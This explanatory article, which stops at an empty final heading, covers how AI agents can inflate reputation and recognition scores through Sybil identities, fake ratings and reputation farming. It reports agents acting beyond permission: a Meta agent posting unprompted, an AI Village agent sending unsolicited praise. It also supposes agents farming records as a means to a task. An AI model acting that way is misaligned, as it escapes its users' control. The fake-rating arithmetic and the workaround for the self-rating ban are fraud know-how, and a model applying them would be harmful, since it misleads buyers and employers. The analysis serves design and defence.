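# How automated agents can inflate ratings, votes and recognition inside institutions

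## What reputation and recognition systems do, and how automated agents reach them

A reputation system collects judgements or records about someone and turns them into a score that others use to decide whether to trust them. Marketplaces, discussion forums and open-source software projects run such systems because most of their members are strangers. In a recognition system, members of an organisation give each other praise, points, badges or awards. AI agents now take part in both. These are AI systems that act through software, such as by posting, voting or submitting work, with little step-by-step human direction. They can give ratings, receive them, and produce in bulk the activity that attracts them. Any of this can cause inflation, a rise in a score that does not reflect a rise in what its designers want it to measure.

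Reputation systems help strangers trade. A buyer who cannot tell a careful seller from a careless one will offer only a middling price. Careful sellers then leave the market to careless ones, a result that the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". A public record gives sellers a reason to be careful. In eBay's early years, buyer and seller rated each other 1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and the site displayed a running total beside each name. A seller might never meet the same buyer again, but later buyers would see that buyer's rating. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe reputation as a loop in which other people observe, judge and record conduct, the record brings trust and further work, and the prospect of losing these discourages bad conduct. Inflation damages this loop by misleading the people who read the score and weakening the reason to earn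 it honestly.

### The four steps behind a score

Every such score depends on who may rate, what they submit, and how the system combines their submissions. The formula that turns many ratings or votes into one score is called an aggregation rule. The score may then unlock pay, promotion, visibility or, in a software project, the right to merge code into the shared version.

Bonusly sells employers a system that lets employees rate one another and gives each of them a balance of points to hand out. Stack Internal is a question-and-answer forum that companies run for their own staff, where any user can vote on colleagues' posts up to a daily limit. Amazon lets customers rate products and gives more weight to ratings from customers whose purchases it can confirm. Some forums limit whose votes count. According to daily.dev's *Reputation explained*, a vote on that programmers' site changes someone's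 reputation only if the voter has at least 250 points, and votes on one's own content never count.

A Bonusly award consists of points and a message, often with a hashtag such as #teamwork. A forum vote is either up or down, and an Amazon rating is one to five stars, usually with some text. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru distinguish human feedback from information that a system gathers automatically. Launchpad, a site where people collaborate on software, uses the automatic kind. According to Launchpad's *Your account karma*, the site logs bug reports, translations and answers to support requests, and once a day gives each action a score. An agent that can file bug reports could raise this kind of score without persuading anyone to vote.

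Designers also choose whether to allow negative ratings. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a system with only positive ratings is immune to people who disparage others, but it gives honest members no way to mark down someone who promotes themselves falsely. Stack Internal uses this design for articles, which users can upvote but not downvote.

Under the rules in Stack Internal's *Reputation and voting*, a user gains ten points for each upvote on a question or answer and fifteen for an accepted answer, loses two for each downvote, and can gain at most 200 points a day from votes. One upvote cancels five downvotes. Reddit, a large public forum, scores a post by its upvotes minus its downvotes and also considers its age, so the newer of two posts with the same score ranks higher, as *What Is Reddit?* explains. Each Reddit user also has a personal total called karma, which Reddit's help page,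 quoted in Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained*, calls only "an approximate reflection" of votes. Amazon used an unweighted average until 2015, when it moved to a machine-learned model that favours newer, more helpful and verified reviews, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. Because Amazon sellers do not know the weights, they can only guess at the effect of one more five-star review, whereas a Stack Internal user can easily calculate what one more vote will add.

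How hard people would try to raise a score depends on what it unlocks. Sellers with strong records can charge more, and an Uber driver whose rating falls below the company's threshold may lose access to the platform, as Hu and colleagues note. On most of Stack Internal's plans, users with 75 points can mark content as obsolete or set a bounty, an offer of points for a good answer. On the business plan, users with 500 points get moderator tools.

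Bonusly points buy rewards such as gift cards, but the recognition records can matter more. Dewey (2026), in *Bonusly MCP*, suggests feeding recognition history into a performance system ahead of a review cycle. Tom Libretto, the president of the recognition company Workhuman, told SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, that an employer could question an AI system that has analysed its recognition data. For example, it could ask who shows the leadership skills that predict a promotion in the next 18 months, or which ten people best fit an open position. Libretto was describing a use for his company's own product and gave no evidence that the answers are accurate. If managers act on them anyway, a friendly note between colleagues can influence a promotion decision. Workhuman's software also coaches people to write fuller award messages, because an AI system can do little with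 "Bob did a great job." An AI assistant can supply the missing detail for any colleague, regardless of what that person actually did.

### Rater, rated party and tool

An agent acts as a rater when it votes, hands out points or assigns a grade. For example, an employee may tell an assistant to send a colleague ten points for help with a customer demonstration. An organisation may also replace a human reviewer with an AI grader, a language model that scores the work of people or other AI systems.

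An agent can also be the rated party. *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard, describes agent registries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In its 2025 draft, each registered agent receives a numbered token, and clients, who may be people or other agents, score its work from 0 to 100. Anyone can look up the number of scores and their average. The rated agent must sign an authorisation before a client can post a score. According to the draft, this only partly prevents spam, because a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities that appear independent, can still inflate an agent's reputation.

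Hu and colleagues doubt that reputation can work for agents at all. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions or memory while keeping its name, so a good record may describe software that no longer exists. An operator can also abandon a bad record and register a new name at little cost. Part of this worry applies to the ERC-8004 draft, which lets an owner transfer the token to someone else and rewrite the agent's registration file while the old scores remain attached to the same number. A bad score still loses the owner business, and owners, unlike their software, have a lasting interest in avoiding that. This partly answers the worry, but only where a new name is expensive.

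In the third role, the agent is a tool of a person who wants a better score. It drafts forum answers, reviews or code, and the person collects the points. Much of this is ordinary assistance, and the person deserves the extra points when the answers are good. It becomes reputation farming when the activity takes little effort and its main purpose is to build a record that others will take as a sign of trustworthiness. The roles can overlap. An employee who has an assistant send praise in the hope of receiving some back is using it as both a rater and a tool.

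### How agents get access

The companies that run these systems have built ways for agents to connect, so agents seldom need to break in. Bonusly offers a connector based on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI tools to other services. An employee adds the connector's address to an AI assistant, signs in and approves the link. The assistant can then look up colleagues and give, edit or delete awards with the same permissions as the employee. Bonusly tells users that the connector "does not run on its own" and acts only when they ask. But Dewey, writing for the same company, also recommends it for agents that act on triggers, for example by starting a recognition flow whenever a deal closes in the sales software Salesforce. The person who sets up such a rule may never consider the individual awards.

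Workplace chat is another route. Slack's *Bonusly* page lists a command, /give, that opens a recognition form inside a conversation. Slack also has its own connector that lets a language model choose and use chat functions that the user has access to. Developer accounts give agents broader access. Boomi's *Bonusly MCP connector* uses an API key, in effect a password for programs, which someone sets up before the agent connects. The agent can then create, change and delete bonuses and manage user records. Stack Internal also accepts upvotes and downvotes through its programming interface.

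Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they do not ensure that it acts only when someone wants it to. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, citing a report by The Information, describes a Meta employee who used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted a reply there without being told to. An agent with permission to vote could likewise cast a vote without being told to.

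Agent registries are even more open, since an agent's owner can register it with a single call to a program on the blockchain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer's post on an Ethereum research forum, reported roughly 200,000 agents and 194,000 pieces of feedback under ERC-8004. If those figures are right, agents average less than one rating each, and a few invented ratings could make a new agent look well established.

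### Deliberate, instrumental and accidental inflation

Inflation is deliberate when an operator (the person or company running an agent) sets out to raise a score. The operator may want sales, a promotion or a following, and has reason to hide the method.

Inflation is instrumental when an agent pursues a higher score as a means to its task, though nobody asked for one. If someone tells an agent to get a change accepted by a software project whose maintainers favour contributors with a long record, the agent might first build a record from trivial corrections. Agents already send praise that no one requested. AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives agents a computer, a group chat and an ambitious goal. One of its agents emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his contributions to computing, which he did not appreciate, according to the software developer Simon Willison.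 The email changed no score, but the same message would have counted as recognition if the agent had sent it through a peer-points scheme.

Accidental inflation comes from defaults, bugs or leniency. VS Code, Microsoft's program for writing software, can add a line to a commit (a saved set of changes) that names the AI assistant Copilot as co-author. The setting was off by default in March 2026, and Microsoft switched it to "all" on 16 April, according to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*. VS Code then credited Copilot on commits by developers who had not used it. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, though it was unclear whether the company had intended the earlier behaviour, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. Counting those lines would have overstated Copilot's contribution. A reviewer or AI grader who marks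 everyone generously also inflates scores accidentally.

The distinction matters mainly because each case needs a different remedy. The threat of a ban may deter an operator who wants the points, but a faulty default has to be corrected, and if the agent finds the method itself, its instructions and permissions have to change. However, the score looks the same in all three cases, and the TechRadar account suggests that even a public investigation of one change may not establish what its makers intended.

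### What a rise in score costs, and who notices

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people gain from raising it. When forum votes bring no reward, people get them mainly by being helpful, so the count is a fair guide to helpfulness. Once votes bring moderator tools or a better performance review, some people will look for the easiest way to get them, which may not involve helping anyone. For example, 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* reported that some Amazon employees admitted to cheating on an internal ranking of AI use, which the company has since closed. Agents add to the problem because they make many kinds of activity easy to produce.

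How badly agents distort a particular score depends first on how much effort a given rise takes. On Stack Internal, a new user starts with one point, so eight upvotes are enough to pass the 75-point threshold. Fifty bring the user to 501 points, which unlocks moderator tools on the business plan, although the daily cap spreads them over three days. Fifty upvotes are a demanding test if fifty colleagues must each read an answer and decide to vote for it, but five colleagues whose agents vote on their behalf can supply them across ten posts with almost no effort.

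People who give or receive undeserved praise have little reason to complain about it. The people it harms, such as a colleague who misses a promotion or a buyer with a faulty toaster, can rarely see where the ratings came from. Developers caught the Copilot error because the false credit appeared in their own commits. Those who run a system can see more, and Stack Internal's *What is reputation?* says that points gained from fraudulent votes disappear when the votes are reversed. ERC-8004 makes feedback public and largely leaves outsiders to decide which reviewers to trust. An agent using an employee's account is harder to catch by either method, because its votes come from a real person's account with that person's permission.

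## Fake identities and the arithmetic of a score

The software that calculates a score can only count accounts, but the people who read the score want to know how many separate judgements went into it. A Sybil attack exploits this difference by having one party control many accounts. The damage depends on how hard it is to create a new identity and how far each one moves the score.

### Why a system cannot tell one person from many

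In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studies networks of computers that store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it, but this fails if one attacker controls all the machines holding the copies. Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they present to others. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Douceur proves that, without a trusted authority to guarantee one identity per entity, members can prevent such attacks only under conditions that a large network cannot meet.

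A member can test strangers directly by setting each one a task that uses up a limited resource, such as a hard puzzle with a deadline. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so an attacker with ten times that member's computing power can pass it under ten names. The tests must also all run at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and keep adding names indefinitely.

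The alternative is to accept anyone for whom enough existing members vouch. If the rule requires ten members to vouch, an attacker who gets ten identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can get multiple identities accepted if honest members run their tests at different times. The attacker presents a different identity to each group of ten members, which then vouches for it. In a network of 1,000 honest members, that yields 100 accepted identities.

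Some systems implicitly rely on an authority to identify participants. Douceur's example is a storage network that identifies machines by their internet addresses, and so relies on whoever allocates the addresses. A workplace recognition system relies on the employer's staff directory in the same way, since each employee gets one account. The directory ensures that the accounts belong to different people, though those people may still let their agents vote for them. A forum that accepts any email address can't ensure even that its accounts belong to different people.

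Douceur opens with the researcher Judith Donath's remark that some claim people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy do limit someone who runs sock puppets (false identities that support their owner's own position or work) by hand, because each needs a believable history and its own writing style. Agents can do much of this work, which in Douceur's terms gives the attacker more resources than the honest member who writes each review personally.

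### The cost of cheap names

New identities also let people escape a bad record, a tactic known as whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much this harms a community. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheats get 0 each, while a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can see the history attached to each name. After every round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves and newcomers replace them.

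When players must keep their names, a simple norm sustains almost complete cooperation: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the norm in the previous round. But a player who can freely take a new name can cheat and return as a newcomer. The players could deter everyone from cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single offense, but then one vandal or mistyped command would end cooperation for the entire community.

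In a sturdier arrangement, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, and newcomers put up with it. A good record is then worth keeping, because anyone who abandons it becomes a newcomer again. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), which is roughly 0.95 when a tenth leave.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must do better than newcomers by some minimum margin, or someone will gain by cheating and starting again. The least wasteful way to create this margin is for an established player to cheat a newcomer. The established player gets 2 and the newcomer gets −1, which creates a gap of 3 while reducing their joint payoff only from 2 to 1. Honest newcomers get this lower payoff too, because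 nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

The 250 points a voter needs on daily.dev are dues of this kind. They also make an established account valuable, which is a reason to farm reputation. In the model, dues are a real loss, and a player who used ten names would lose ten times as much. Where the dues consist of routine posts or small corrections, an agent can meet them on many accounts at once with very little effort.

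Friedman and Resnick consider two alternatives. An entry fee for each name would discourage whitewashing, but a fee large enough to deter rich players would keep poor ones out. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where an intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person in each community. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a document through a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Players can then trust newcomers again without learning who they are.

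This restores Douceur's trusted authority, though with less power to expose people. Someone could still obtain extra pseudonyms by using other people's real identities. One owner may also have good reasons to run hundreds of agents, so a registry of agents would have to limit each owner's influence, however many agents they run.

### Which formulas can resist fake identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, show that a large class of scoring formulas cannot solve the problem. A designer might, for example, give more weight to raters who are themselves well rated, as Google's PageRank did for web pages. Cheng and Friedman represent a reputation system as a graph, with a point for each member and an arrow for the trust one member places in another. A reputation function turns the graph into a score for each member. It is symmetric if the scores depend only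 on the pattern of arrows, so that renaming members does not change their scores. It is sybilproof if no member can gain by adding fake members.

No symmetric function is sybilproof unless it gives everyone the same score. To see why, suppose Ana ranks below Ben. She creates a fake counterpart for every member of the network and copies every arrow. She needs no help from honest members, because every copied arrow runs from one fake to another. The copy has the same pattern as the original network, so a symmetric function must give the fake Ben the same score as the real one. Ana now controls an identity that ranks level with Ben. Weighting raters by their own reputation does not prevent this, because the copying reproduces the weights too.

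An attacker may need far fewer fakes than this. According to Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016), no symmetric function can stop members from improving their rank with extra identities, even if each member may add only one.

Asymmetric functions can do better. They start from a member whom the reader already trusts and measure how much trust reaches everyone else. Ana's duplicate network has no link to the starting point, so its members score zero. In an example from *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to an attacker's group. At most 20 units of trust can enter the group, however many identities the attacker creates and however highly they rate one another.

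According to Loiseau's slides, members can't use fakes to raise their own value if the score is based on the maximum flow of trust, but they may still improve their rank. Ranking members by their shortest path from the trusted member prevents both. Ana could cut off members whose shortest path runs through her, but this wouldn't improve her rank, because they are further from the trusted member than she is and already rank below her.

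With these functions, the score depends on where the reader starts. A marketplace that wants to show every buyer the same score has to choose the trusted starting points itself. Most use a simpler rule, such as an average that treats all accounts alike. That average is symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem implies that it is open to attack, but the number of fake accounts an attack needs depends on the formula.

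### How many fakes it takes

Suppose that a product has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, on a scale whose maximum is *M*. Someone wants to raise the mean to a target *t* by adding *k* ratings, all at the maximum. The old ratings add up to *nm* and the new ones to *kM*, so the new mean is (*nm* + *kM*)/(*n* + *k*). It reaches the target when *nm* + *kM* ≥ *t*(*n* + *k*), which rearranges to

*k* ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*M* − *t*).

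The top of the fraction is the total by which the existing ratings fall short of the target. Each fake makes up *M* − *t* of that shortfall.

A seller whose product has 40 ratings averaging 3.8 out of 5 needs 56 fake five-star ratings to raise the average to 4.5. The existing ratings are a combined 40 × 0.7 = 28 stars below the target, and each fake is 0.5 stars above it, so the seller needs 28 / 0.5 = 56 fakes. The product then has 152 + 280 = 432 stars over 96 ratings, which averages 4.5, and 58% of the ratings are fake.

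The number of fakes needed grows in proportion to the number of existing ratings. A product with four ratings and the same mean needs six fakes, while one with 400 ratings needs 560. New products and new agents are therefore the easiest to inflate. The number also rises steeply as the target mean nears the top of the scale. Raising the mean of the same 40 ratings to 4.8 takes 200 fakes, and no number of fakes can bring it to 5 if any honest rating is lower.

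Display rules can help the attacker. If a site rounds to the nearest half star, a mean of 4.25 appears as 4.5, and 24 fakes are enough. Damaging a competitor takes even fewer. Ten one-star ratings lower a mean of 4.5 over 40 ratings to 3.8, because each is so far below the target. A net vote count gives even less protection, since each fake vote adds one point regardless of how many honest votes there are.

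All of this assumes that the system limits each rating to the scale. If it accepts any number, the seller in the example needs only one fake rating, of 32.5. Using the median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted, prevents this because one added rating, however large, can shift the middle by only half a place.

The median may be easier than the mean to inflate with many fake identities. Suppose that 15 of the 40 ratings are already fives and the other 25 are lower. Eleven five-star fakes bring the total to 51 ratings, of which 26 are fives. The median is the 26th rating, which is now a five. Raising the median to the top of the scale therefore took 11 fakes, whereas raising the mean to 4.5 took 56. In general, if *h* of the *n* ratings are already at the maximum, it takes *n* − 2*h* + 1 fakes to move the median there. With no fives among the 40, the seller would need 41 fakes.

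Statisticians measure how well a score resists manipulation by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move the result arbitrarily far. It is zero for a mean of unbounded values and one half for a median. A median therefore offers protection only if the attacker cannot create enough fake identities to become the majority.

### An open registry of agents

The ERC-8004 registry gives a rare chance to observe such attacks, because every rating is public and anyone can open a new identity. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all identity and feedback events on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains, from the registry's launch on each chain in late January or early February 2026 to 13 May 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that blockchain-based markets for AI had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October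 2026.

The standard's identity registry can link each agent's token to a file that describes the agent's services. The reputation registry holds the feedback. Each feedback record contains the reviewer's wallet address, a number and up to two free-text tags that name what the number measures. It may also link to an outside file with evidence such as proof of payment. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running on the three chains.

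The deployed contracts drop the 2025 draft's limits on scores and on who may review. They accept any score from −10^38 to 10^38, from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A summary function returns the mean score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one more record of about −155,000 would bring the mean to zero.

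Scores can be distorted even without an attacker. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures, which the standard expresses in dollars. Anyone who averaged an agent's records without separating them by tag would add dollars to quality scores.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
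| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers (wallets) | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The cost in the table is the fee for writing one record to the blockchain. At the Base price, the 56 fakes in the earlier example would cost about 15 cents. They would not require 56 wallets, because the contract lets one wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer left 1,181 records for a single agent.

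Most agents need far fewer than 56. Rated agents had on average 2.0 records on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base, so there was little honest feedback to outweigh. For tags that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues calculated how many additional ratings of 100 would bring an agent's mean to 90. The median agent on each chain needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

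There is little money to steal so far. Among Base agents with payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of one record. The tracing rule left out many payments, so the true amounts may be higher. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

### How the study found Sybils, and how it could err

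A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency before it can pay fees, and the blockchain records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers' wallets that had the same first funder. They also merged groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one blockchain. The table shows the percentage of reviewers in these groups.

Accounts funded from the same source are not necessarily controlled by the same person or group. Customers who withdraw currency from the same exchange may all receive it from one exchange wallet, and a platform that pays its new users' first fees would also appear as their shared funder. Xiong and colleagues left out funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) but do not describe removing exchange wallets, so some of the flagged reviewers may be independent people. Zhang and colleagues, who summarise the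 study, call the groups "candidate coordinated campaigns", which fits the evidence better than calling every flagged reviewer a proven Sybil.

The method would also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source or funds them all through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues looked beyond the main rule and found one operator on Base who had funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

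The behaviour of the largest groups supports the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all feedback on that chain. About 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Twenty unrelated reviewers would be very unlikely to behave this way, though a single automated rating service might. Such a service could be honest, but the registry would still show its ratings as coming from twenty reviewers.

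Removing the flagged feedback lowered scores on Ethereum but raised them on BNB Smart Chain and Base. On Ethereum, agents that also had other feedback lost a median of 11 points, and those with a valid registration file and a declared service lost 15.9. Flagged reviewers there had inflated the scores of the agents that a customer was most likely to consider. The median score rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. On these two chains, the flagged reviews mainly gave agents a record that they would otherwise have lacked. On Base, 24,822 rated agents had no other feedback, so if the flags are right, no independent reviewer has judged whether those agents are good or bad.

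On each chain, at least 98.7% of feedback records included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that agent payments there use. These findings do not depend on the funding analysis, so they would hold even if many of the Sybil flags were wrong. The other reviewers may still have used the agents, since some services are free and some people pay by other means.

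### Why the ban on self-rating fails, and what could replace it

The contract rejects feedback from a wallet that belongs to the agent's registered owner or an authorised operator. An owner can get around this by sending a few cents to a new wallet and posting the rating from there. The ban is meant to apply to whoever controls the wallet, but the contract can only compare addresses and has no information about who controls them. A longer list of forbidden addresses would not help, because the owner can always create a new one.

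The raw mean was not meant to measure trust in ERC-8004, whose summary function requires users to name the reviewers whose feedback should count. Cheng and Friedman's theorem leaves this approach open because users start with reviewers they already trust. But a newcomer to the market knows no reviewers. Under the specification, other services are supposed to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

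They recommend several changes to the standard. A shared test should show whether a registered agent is live, because only 3% to 15% of agents, depending on the chain, had both a valid registration file and a declared service. Each tag should have a fixed unit and range. The summary function should limit each reviewer's contribution and use a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values. Reviewers should have to cite a real payment or task. Influence over a score should cost more as more money depends on that score.

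Fixed ranges and a median would stop one absurd number from distorting a score, but they would do little against someone rating from many wallets while agents have so few ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, all below the maximum of 100, five fake ratings of 100 raise its median to 100. Recording those five ratings on Base costs less than two cents in fees. The median therefore also needs rules that make each identity or each rating more expensive.

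The recommendation most directly aimed at Sybils is to limit each funder's influence. The system would group wallets with a common source of funds, cap what each group can contribute, and extend the self-rating ban to the owner's whole group. This would have caught the 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain. But errors in the funding analysis would then become errors in the registry. Honest customers of one large exchange could end up sharing a single cap, while an attacker who used several exchanges would get several. Xiong and colleagues also mention basing the groups on verified identities, which would avoid this problem but require a trusted authority. They have not built or tested any of these changes.

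## What review fraud shows about bought and generated ratings

Consumer reviews are the best-measured case of paid rating inflation, because sellers recruited reviewers in Facebook groups where researchers could watch them. Amazon sellers usually paid the full price of the product for a single five-star review, and many still made a profit. A fake rating of an agent on the Base blockchain costs far less, only a fraction of a cent.

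### How sellers buy reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into these groups from October 2019 to June 2020. The assistants picked requests for reviews more or less at random, found each product on Amazon, and recorded when its seller started and stopped recruiting. Their sample had about 1,500 products. On a typical day in 2020, about 23 groups were active, with an average of 16,000 members each, though some people probably belonged to several.

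A seller posts a photo of the product. A group member finds it on Amazon by keyword, buys it, waits about ten days and leaves a five-star review. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer bought the product, Amazon marks the review as a "Verified Purchase".

He and colleagues work out when such a review pays for itself. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller loses the $15, plus about $4.37 in sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's 8% commission, so the review costs $19.37. An ordinary sale earns the seller $8 after Amazon's commission. The review therefore breaks even if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. In general, the break-even number is

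(1 − λ + *f* + *c*)/(λ − *c*),

where λ is the seller's margin before Amazon's commission, *f* is the tax and PayPal fee, and *c* is the commission, all as shares of the price. If the same $25 product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews thus pay best for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price, which often means poor ones. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment.

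The 56 fake ratings that raised a product from 3.8 to 4.5 stars in the earlier example would cost about $1,085 at $19.37 each. Attacking a competitor costs more per review because the attacker pays full price for the competitor's product. The attacker also shares any benefit with the competitor's other rivals.

### What happened to sales and ratings

Sherry He and colleagues tracked Amazon products before, during and after fake-review campaigns, and compared them with 2,714 competing products. The average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but products kept most of their gains in Amazon's search rankings for at least two months after the campaign ended.

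Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during the campaigns, so the results alone don't show what the reviews achieved. A purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, helps separate the effects. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time, and the purge wiped out most of what they would have gained. The sales rank of these products rose by about 22%, and a higher number means fewer sales. For products whose sellers recruited at other times, it fell by about 16%. The difference between the groups disappears if the purge is dated four weeks earlier or later in the calculations.

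The comparison relies on only 74 products, which were older and had more reviews than the rest. The researchers matched the two groups on age and number of reviews, and found no detectable difference in how their prices and advertising changed. The reviews themselves therefore probably increased sales.

After Amazon sellers ended their campaigns of buying reviews, their products' ratings fell below where they had been when the campaigns began, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Some economists had argued that fake reviews could be harmless or even useful, as advertising can be, because they help a good new product attract its first customers, who then praise it honestly. If that were the usual pattern, ratings would have stayed high. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did worst, and two months after their campaigns ended, more than a fifth of their new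 ratings were one star. Complaints after a campaign were more often about products that broke or wasted the buyer's money. Some customers may have been trying to correct an inflated average, but they too had expected a better product.

### The cost to honest sellers

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, used the same sample to estimate the effect on everyone else. They surveyed Amazon shoppers about how common they thought fake reviews were, modelled how shoppers judge quality from ratings, and simulated the market without fakes. The table compares the market with fakes to the simulated one.

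| | Products that bought reviews | Honest products |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | +25.4% | −4.1% |
| Median change in price | +$0.23 | −$0.06 |
| Profit | +25% | −4.7% |

A 2025 version puts the changes in units sold at +27.2% and −4.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

Honest sellers lose customers to products with bought ratings. They also lose out because shoppers who know about fakes trust every good rating less, including earned ones. In the 2024 model, fake ratings would cut honest sellers' profits by about 3% if shoppers suspected nothing. Shoppers' suspicion would cut those profits by nearly 2% even if all the fakes were removed.

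In the model, shoppers also lose, by up to 1% of the price of a typical purchase. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, found a much larger loss, about 12 cents per dollar spent, in an experiment that showed some shoppers fake reviews. The experiment measured the harm to people who saw fake reviews while choosing a product, whereas the model averages over a market in which only about a sixth of the units sold were products with bought reviews.

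### Which businesses cheat

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examines restaurant reviews on Yelp, where reviewers do not have to buy anything through the site. Luca and Zervas could not see who had paid for a review, so they used the reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fraud. A restaurant was more likely to cheat when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less. Restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable fake reviews.

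The filter could mislead if it is stricter with some kinds of restaurant than others, so Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that a Yelp sting had caught trying to obtain fake reviews. The results supported the main findings.

The Amazon findings fit the link between weak reputations and buying fake reviews better than the products' ratings suggest. When the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers, the products had an average rating of 4.4, slightly above their competitors, and a median of 45 reviews. Only 8% had none. But sales had typically been falling for several weeks before the campaign, and earlier campaigns may already have raised the ratings. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that fake reviews added an average of 0.7 stars to the ratings of products that bought them, so many would have looked weak without them.

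Profit explains much of why some sellers buy reviews and others don't. In the model by Gandhi and colleagues, most sellers who bought reviews would recover the cost of one within a few quarters, but only about half of honest sellers' products would do so within two years. Some honest sellers would still have profited from buying reviews but didn't, probably because they feared punishment or would have felt guilty.

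### What language models change

Software could write passable reviews before ChatGPT. *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017) describes attacks that used a neural network to write reviews, but the attacker first had to train it on real reviews of the same kind of product or business. With a current language model, the attacker needs only a prompt and some product details.

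How much a language model saves depends on what else a review costs. In the $19.37 example, the seller pays nothing for the writing because most Facebook reviewers accepted the free product as payment for everything they did, so a model barely lowers the cost of a verified Amazon review. On sites that accept reviews without a purchase, writing is a much larger part of the work, and a model can do it in any quantity and language, though the attacker still needs accounts that look independent.

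Software can also control when reviews appear. Hired writers tend to deliver their reviews all at once, and *Automated Crowdturfing* notes that such a burst is easy to detect. A program could spread the reviews over weeks, though some operators apparently don't spread them out. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) examined reviews of more than 72,000 companies and found that the share of one-star reviews rose and the share of five-star reviews fell in the week after AI developers launched new models or cut prices. Average ratings dropped the most after about three to five days.

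The paper interprets this as a shift from praising one's own business to attacking competitors. That is plausible where an attacker no longer has to buy the competitor's product or pay a writer. But the evidence concerns timing, not who wrote the reviews or whether they were false.

### Can anyone tell?

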